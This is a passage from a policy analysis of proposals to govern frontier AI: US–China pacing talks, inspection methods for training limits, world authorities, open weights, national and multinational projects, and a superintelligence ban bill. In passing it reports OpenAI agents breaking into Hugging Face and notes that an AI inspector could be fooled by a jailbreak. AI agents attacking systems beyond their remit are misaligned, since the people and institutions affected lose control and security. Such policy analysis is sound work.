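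Falcucci points out that Amodei mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent doesn't support seeking a large lead before negotiating. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The talks began in 1969, when the Soviet arsenal was approaching the size of the American one. But in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

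A country that is behind may therefore accept a ban that protects everyone, but it has good reason to refuse a limit that would keep it behind. Of the agreements with China that Amodei has in mind, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons looks possible while the United States leads. A limit on training would be much harder to get unless China received something in return. Export controls could help if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for inspections. If Washington intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they give China no reason to agree.

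### The employees' letter and the talks so far

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* had almost 1,400 signatures by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. thezvi stresses that the signatories did not ask for a pause. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's.

IFP found the letter's request too vague to act on and made 23 recommendations of its own. It wants the government to define which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Most of the recommendations are preparations, such as Congress giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and CAISI working with industry on ways to verify an agreement. IFP also proposes a competition in which teams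 sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

Two of the recommendations concern diplomacy. In the first, the United States and China would develop common guidelines for the risks of automated AI research and discuss which verification methods they might accept. Common guidelines have a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024. In the second, ten members of an international network of AI institutes would work on the same problems and cooperate with countries outside the network, such as China.

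After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Exchanging information is the weakest of the four forms of cooperation, but it could still prevent a disaster. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American military operation. A quick call from Washington could have explained what had happened, although OpenAI took a week to work it out.

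Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The council could therefore extend a US–China agreement to the rest of the world, but it can't replace one.

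### What inspectors could check

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing. Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and later look for it in a data centre. IFP suggests that the US government keep such a registry. But a registry would miss chips sold before it began, and it would cover Chinese factories only if China agreed. According to MeriTalk, the historian Chris Miller told senators that once a chip enters China, "we have no further control over it".

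Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Intelligence agencies can look for them with satellites and infrared sensors and compare what they find with the sites a country has declared. Finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder, and IFP describes four methods for doing it.

| Method | How it works | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
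| Power meters | Training tends to draw power in large, coordinated peaks, while running a finished model draws it more evenly | Disguise the pattern or tamper with the meter |
| Secure reporting by chips | The chip reports facts about the code it is running | Alter the chip |
| Spot checks | Inspectors' equipment repeats a random sample of the declared work and compares the results | Do the forbidden work on undeclared chips |
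| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads confidential records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then has its memory wiped | Trick the AI system with a jailbreak |

None of these methods is ready. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on them, by an optimistic count. A serious agreement would probably combine several methods, because evading a meter, a chip and a spot check at once is harder than evading any one of them.

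Some limits may be impossible to verify even with mature technology. IFP's example is a rule that developers may use reinforcement learning only to make a model better aligned. The same calculation could make a model safer, more capable or both, and a meter can't measure what the engineers intended. Amodei's waiting period would also be hard to enforce abroad, because someone would have to check how a company's staff were using its newest model. A limit on total computation is easier to check, but it would stop a lot of harmless work. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

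Nuclear inspection is an encouraging precedent in some ways. The United States and the Soviet Union verified agreements without trusting each other. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers and review camera footage. They also rely on governments for intelligence about sites a country may have hidden. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at sites the inspectors visited, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

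AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can learn a lot by weighing uranium, but they can't tell from the number of chips whether those chips are translating emails or training a dangerous model. Looking more closely may expose trade secrets or military work. The theft of a trained model is also harder to notice than the theft of a bomb, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. And the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls several-fold every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

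### Could anyone enforce a deal?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of powerful AI, Amodei wrote that he didn't see how democracies could convince authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its economic and military value and the clear lack of "any meaningful enforcement mechanism". By September he thought an agreement was worth attempting, as long as governments took the difficulty of verification seriously.

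Some agreements would be much easier to enforce than he suggested in January. Two rivals can enforce an agreement without a world police force if each can catch the other cheating early enough to respond, for example by resuming its own training. The important question is how much a rival could gain by cheating before the other responds.

If China agreed to stop large training runs but secretly kept a tenth of its AI chips, a run that would take three months on all its chips would take about 30 months on the hidden ones. The United States would have that long to notice the electricity use, find the missing chips or hear from a defector. It would have less time if Chinese researchers found more efficient methods, and much less if they had AI that could improve itself.

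The simplest deal would be for the United States and China to destroy a large share of their chips in front of each other's inspectors. Nobody would have to examine confidential code. But both countries would lose valuable services, and they would have to agree on how much each would destroy. If each destroyed half, the United States would still have ten times as much computing power as China. China would probably demand equal totals, so the United States would have to give up its advantage.

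Theft is a more serious gap. IFP says AI companies can't currently prevent a well-resourced government from stealing a model's weights. A government could therefore keep every promise about training and still steal a frontier model that a company had trained before the limit took effect. Better security would have to come before or with an agreement.

Amodei was right that no adequate mechanism existed in January, and none exists now. Governments may still be able to build one. They could start counting chips fairly soon, long before anyone can reliably inspect the work those chips do. The bigger obstacle at the moment is that neither government wants a limit.

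### Would enforcement require mass surveillance?

A common objection is that any ban on dangerous AI would eventually require governments to monitor every computer. A body with that much access to people's lives would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

Today, a limit on frontier training wouldn't require anything like this. Reaching the 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's framework within 12 days would take about ten thousand of the chips in the earlier example. Only large organisations have that many, and inspectors could watch their data centres without reading anyone's messages.

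But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until it has fallen a hundredfold is

log(100) / log(*r*) years.

The table shows how long it would take for a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today to come within reach of much smaller groups.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Until 100 chips could train it in 12 days (10^23 FLOP) | Until one chip could (10^21 FLOP) |
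|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given performance is falling vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that it had halved about every eight months, a nearly 3-fold fall each year. IFP thinks the rate may now be at least 10-fold a year. Its figure includes gains from better data and from techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning moves some of the computation from training to use, so a small group might still need many chips to do much damage with a model that took little computation to train.

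The last column, a ten-thousandfold fall, assumes that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate throughout, which may well be impossible. The middle column is more plausible. A hundred chips fit into about a dozen servers, which a university or medium-sized company could own. Inspectors would have to cover many thousands of organisations instead of a few dozen, and the legal limit would have to fall every year to keep the same capability out of reach.

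This would be intrusive for businesses, but not yet mass surveillance. A good gaming computer, at about a tenth of the chip's speed, would still need more than 30 years to perform 10^23 operations. As long as one chip isn't enough, governments could license owners of large numbers of AI chips, much as they license people who handle explosives, and leave everyone else alone.

The surveillance objection is therefore weak against an agreement that lasts a few years, but it gets stronger the longer the agreement has to last. If a capability first became dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have about two to four more years than the table shows. Restricting research into efficient training might gain more time, but it would be a mistake for anyone worried about surveillance, because the authorities would have to monitor what scientists read, write and discuss. It would be better to use the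 time an agreement provides to build defences, such as fixing software and detecting new diseases early, so that fewer capabilities are dangerous once they spread.

### A world authority

Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI thinks restrictions on releasing models don't address the main problem. In his response to Amodei's June essay, he argued that humanity will survive superintelligence only if there are global restrictions on developing powerful AI. Countries could agree on such restrictions, but a single authority that decided who may train powerful AI would go further.

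The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is one model for such an authority. The authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, licensed and inspected the rest, and punished violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. Soviet leaders believed this would leave the United States armed while inspectors searched the Soviet Union.

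An AI authority could be less powerful than this. If it only issued permits, it wouldn't need its own chips or models, and its members could keep control of their armies. It would then be a long way from a singleton. An authority that trained the only frontier models would be far more dangerous, because whoever controlled its staff might control everyone else.

Even a permit office would need rules for disagreements. If any member could block a permit, one government could stop training everywhere and demand favours for its consent. Majority voting would let the majority approve its own developers and refuse everyone else's. A sensible compromise would apply the same published limit to every country and require broad agreement to change it. The office's powers should also expire after a few years unless its members renew them. Otherwise, a single member could prevent the others from abolishing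 it.

With those restrictions, a world authority would resemble an agreement on limits with inspections, plus a permanent staff. The staff could adjust the limit as training became more efficient, whereas governments might take years to negotiate a change. But governments could get most of this advantage by writing a yearly reduction into the agreement from the start.

### Countries without frontier developers

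Most countries have no frontier developer and would have little say in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that these countries could lose influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race. They would still gain from a deal that prevented an accident, because a botnet or an engineered disease would spread beyond the country that caused it.

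Other countries already depend on decisions made in the US. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government's action against Anthropic in June cut off access to the company's best models worldwide. A Brazilian hospital that relied on Claude Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, with no say in the decision and no practical way to appeal. Democracies could make this less likely by adopting a common standard that requires governments to give notice before cutting off foreign customers, except in emergencies.

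A limit on training could also preserve the current ranking of countries in AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The others agreed not to build any, and in return were promised help with peaceful nuclear energy and talks on disarmament. India refused to sign and later built a bomb. Under an AI agreement, countries without frontier developers would probably want guaranteed access to good models in return for giving up the chance to train their own. As the limit fell, inspectors would also visit universities and companies in countries that had never come close to developing frontier models.

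These countries do have some bargaining power. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to making the best chips, and both American and Chinese developers use data centres in other countries. NDTV reports that when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. An inspection agreement that left out such countries would have an obvious gap, so they could demand seats among the inspectors and access to models as a condition of joining.

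## Other ways to keep control of AI out of few hands

Amodei's plan leaves frontier AI with private companies and gives other people ways to watch and stop them. Some people would instead make the models themselves widely available, or rely on competition to restrain each company. Others would give frontier AI to one government or to many owners, and a bill in Congress would forbid the most powerful systems.

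### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. News Anyway reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, and that some US officials responded by calling for restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from American companies dated 24 July, argues against limits on open models. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the notable absentee, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

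The signatories argue that open models keep the benefits of AI from ending up in a few hands. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose access to it the way Anthropic's customers did in June. Outside researchers can also study the model's weights, which gives them a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

But nobody can recall an open model after its release. The signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. No government could take Kimi K3 off the market the way the Commerce Department did with Fable in an evening. If a later open model turned out to help people make a virus, its developer could not add a filter to the copies already in use.

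The signatories reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. This argument is strong when the threat is hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. It is much weaker for biological attacks, since a vaccine can take months to develop and longer to distribute.

Wide access to a model also doesn't give everyone equal power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running one copy would take at least ten chips. A university could afford that, but a company with 100,000 chips could run up to 10,000 copies.

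The best models may not be open. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, writes that Chinese developers have matched the best American models, but IFP estimates an eight-month gap. OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping their own strongest models closed. Open weights protect customers well against a supplier that overcharges them or cuts them off, but offer little protection against a company that keeps a far better model to itself.

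### Self-regulation and competition

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He prefers voluntary commitments and wants American companies to win the AI race.

There is a respectable case for this. Officials can't abuse a power that Congress never gave them. A company can change a safety practice in a day, while a law may take years. Rival developers also have the expertise to spot one another's failures and a commercial reason to publicise them. Altman made a related argument in August, a few weeks before he endorsed pacing, when he said that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss in the long term, according to News Anyway. That claim is far too sweeping, as drug testing and building codes show,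 but he was right that fear of AI could lead people to accept too much central control.

However, rivals mostly see what a company sells, not what it uses internally. Voluntary promises are also easy to drop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, lists past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That claim is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, though OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

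Defenders of competition can answer that the leading companies are only months apart, so one that behaved badly would soon lose customers and staff to another. This check works while the companies are close, but not if recursive self-improvement puts one far ahead.

The Trump administration hasn't consistently left companies alone, as the Fable suspension showed. In September, Trump also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies therefore face few written rules but can't count on being left to regulate themselves.

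### A single national project

A government could nationalise the leading developers or combine their staff and chips in a new organisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this against keeping several projects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

With one project, Western companies would no longer race each other. Their combined chips might also extend the lead over China, and the project could use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Government security could make the model harder to steal.

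Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that these benefits would be large. Regulation could slow several companies without merging them. China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

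Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, for three reasons:

- **No rivals.** Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing or find a hidden loyalty.
- **Less access.** The project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a competitor.
- **Closer ties to government.** A president can pay much more attention to one project than to five, so the project and the White House would become less independent of each other.

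Good design could reduce these problems. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and Congress could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a project without competitors could abandon such rules and lose little, whereas a company that stops selling its best model loses money.

Forethought concludes that centralising AI development in a single project is probably harmful on balance, though it says the question is very unclear and calls its analysis a rough research note. Events in 2026 strengthen the case against such a project. The officials who suspended Fable without publishing a standard would have had even more discretion over a model they owned. METR could hardly have published its findings on the Hugging Face attack if the agents had belonged to a classified government project.

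### Projects with many owners

Several governments could own an AI project together. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed Intelsat as a model. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran a shared network of communications satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, Western European countries had 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the remaining 8.5 per cent.

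Important decisions needed the largest member's share of the votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which came to 73.5 per cent at the start. The United States, as the largest member, could therefore block any decision, but it needed nearly a third of the other members' votes to pass an important one. From 1973, votes depended mainly on how much each country used the satellites, and no country could cast more than 40 per cent.

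For AI, this would give the United States enough control to make joining attractive and give allies a real say. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note by MacAskill, includes a draft treaty in plain English to show how such a project might work. He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable. The work is unfinished, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to take most of it further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

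Satellites are an easier case than AI, because a member that lost a vote over a satellite could still rely on its army to defend it. An American company managed the Intelsat network in its early years. In an AI project, whoever ran daily operations could use the model without asking for a vote. To guard against this, the other members could station their own engineers in the project and require several governments to approve any major use of a new model. But if the project were in the United States, the US government could still seize the chips and weights.

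Some countries might stay out of the project. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and helped set up a rival network in 1971, and China might do the same with AI. If China joined instead, and the project became the only place where anyone could train frontier models, it would come much closer to a singleton.

In Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal, Open Global Investment, private companies would develop AGI under rules set by the government of the country where they operate, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would profit from the companies' success, so they would have less reason to sabotage them or start a rival project. The proposal relies on existing company law and needs no treaty, so it could begin much sooner than an Intelsat for AI.

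Anthropic's stock market listing is a partial test of the idea. At the offer price, 1 per cent of the company cost about $15 billion, more than most countries without frontier developers could afford. Companies can also issue shares with few or no votes, and a foreign shareholder can't do much if the host government takes control of the model. Bostrom's plan could spread the profits from AI widely but would spread control far less. Wealthy governments could buy shares on behalf of poorer ones, but they would probably want to keep the voting rights.

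### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop anyone from having this power. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

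Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might have met that definition. The press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

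The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive humans, so the department would have to decide how much of that capacity would make a system illegal.

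According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a dangerous system taken offline or have it disabled. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

An advantage of a ban over every other arrangement is that nobody has to be trusted with superintelligence if nobody builds it. Some people in the industry support a ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

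The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress and make life less affordable. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he, too, hopes for medical breakthroughs. People could keep using much of the existing AI, though the pause would delay some useful new models along with the dangerous ones. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The bill would make an international ban a goal of American policy, but its pause would start without one.

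A ban could also concentrate power if it exempted governments. In their summaries, the sponsors say that no "person or entity" could develop superintelligence. Courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government itself, so a ban should explicitly cover the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Otherwise the Pentagon might claim the right to develop superintelligence even though companies could not.

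AI weaker than superintelligence could still help someone seize power. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger is the people who control the technology. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent a government from using current AI for mass surveillance.

### Is Amodei's plan too weak?

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan would let dangerous work continue. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. The waiting period alone would not prevent that, but the power to stop training could slow progress a great deal if the authorities used it.

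Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object, more fundamentally, that nobody knows how to tell reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, so judging models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval while they carry on. A permanent ban has a similar problem, because someone must recognise superintelligence before it is too late. The temporary pause avoids this by stopping development well before that point, though it would also stop some safe models.

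Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an October industry draft. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock believes Anthropic's explanation is that supporting the draft was a mistake, which he finds implausible. If his account is accurate, Congress should judge Anthropic by the bills it supports in 2027 rather than by the November essay, though the plan itself could still be good.

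### The four questions compared

The table assumes that each arrangement works as its supporters intend, so it treats Amodei's plan as a US law, not as the voluntary steps that companies had taken by December.

| | Who can act alone? | Who can see it? | Who can stop it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Any developer, and anyone with enough chips to run a published model | Everyone, but only for published models | Nobody, after publication | No, because copies remain |
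| Self-regulation and competition | Each developer | Its staff and the outsiders it invites | Its managers and board | Yes, while rivals are close behind |
| Single national project | The president or the project's head, unless the law requires consent from others | Officials with clearance and some legislators | Congress, courts, or staff who refuse | Yes, if the government still obeys courts and elections |
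| Intelsat for AI | No single member on important decisions, though the host could seize the project | Member governments and their engineers | Members with enough votes to block a decision | Members can leave, but the host may keep the model |
| Open Global Investment | The company's managers, within the host government's rules | The host's regulators, and shareholders through company reports | The host government or, more slowly, shareholders | Shareholders can replace the board if they have the votes |
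| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody legally, if the ban binds governments too | The new department, if developers file honest plans | The department and the courts | Yes, Congress can repeal it |
| Amodei's plan | A developer, until the agency objects | Embedded evaluators and the agency, then the public | The agency | Yes, Congress can change the law |

### A company pulls far ahead

Suppose a company called Cedar finishes training a model and finds that it is far better than any rival's at research, hacking and planning. Its managers want to start using the model inside the company the next day without telling anyone.

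Under self-regulation, Cedar's staff and any evaluators it had let in would know about the danger. They could object on Monday, but the managers could overrule them. California's officials might read about the danger in the summary of internal risks that state law normally requires every three months, but they couldn't order Cedar to stop. Open weights would change very little. Rivals would have good models of their own, but nothing would oblige Cedar to publish its new model or even mention it.

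If Cedar were a national project, its director could tell the president within the hour, and a worried president could halt the work immediately. But the president might be the one who wanted to use the model in secret. An objection would then have to come from staff with security clearances or from a few legislators, if anyone told them. A court case could take weeks, even if somebody had the evidence and legal standing to bring one.

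In an Intelsat for AI, engineers from other member countries would probably know before training ended. If the treaty treated internal use as an important decision, those countries could insist on a vote before Tuesday. If the treaty treated it as routine, a member with 61 per cent of the votes could approve it alone. Under Open Global Investment, shareholders would find out much later. A listed American company must report certain events within four business days, but finishing a model isn't one of them, so they might hear nothing until Cedar's next quarterly report or later. Under this arrangement, only the host government's rules could stop Cedar on Tuesday.

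The Sanders–Casar bill would involve the government earliest. Cedar would have needed to submit its plans before training began, and the department could have rejected them months before that Monday. If Cedar had hidden the run or lied about its purpose, the department would have had to find out through monitoring or from an employee. The threat of prison would give employees a strong reason to come forward, but it would also give managers a strong reason to keep the secret.

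Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would probably see the model's abilities grow during training. Cedar would have to assess the risks before using the model internally, and the agency could forbid that use. An agency with emergency powers might act within a day or two of a warning. Even if the agency did nothing, Cedar would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successors.

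However, the waiting period covers only that kind of research. Unless the agency objected, Cedar could use the model to plan takeovers of its competitors the day after assessing the risks. Cedar could also offer the government exclusive use of the model in return for approval. Congress could make both harder by requiring a developer to send its assessment to the agency and to a committee of Congress at least two weeks before using the model internally for anything other than safety testing.
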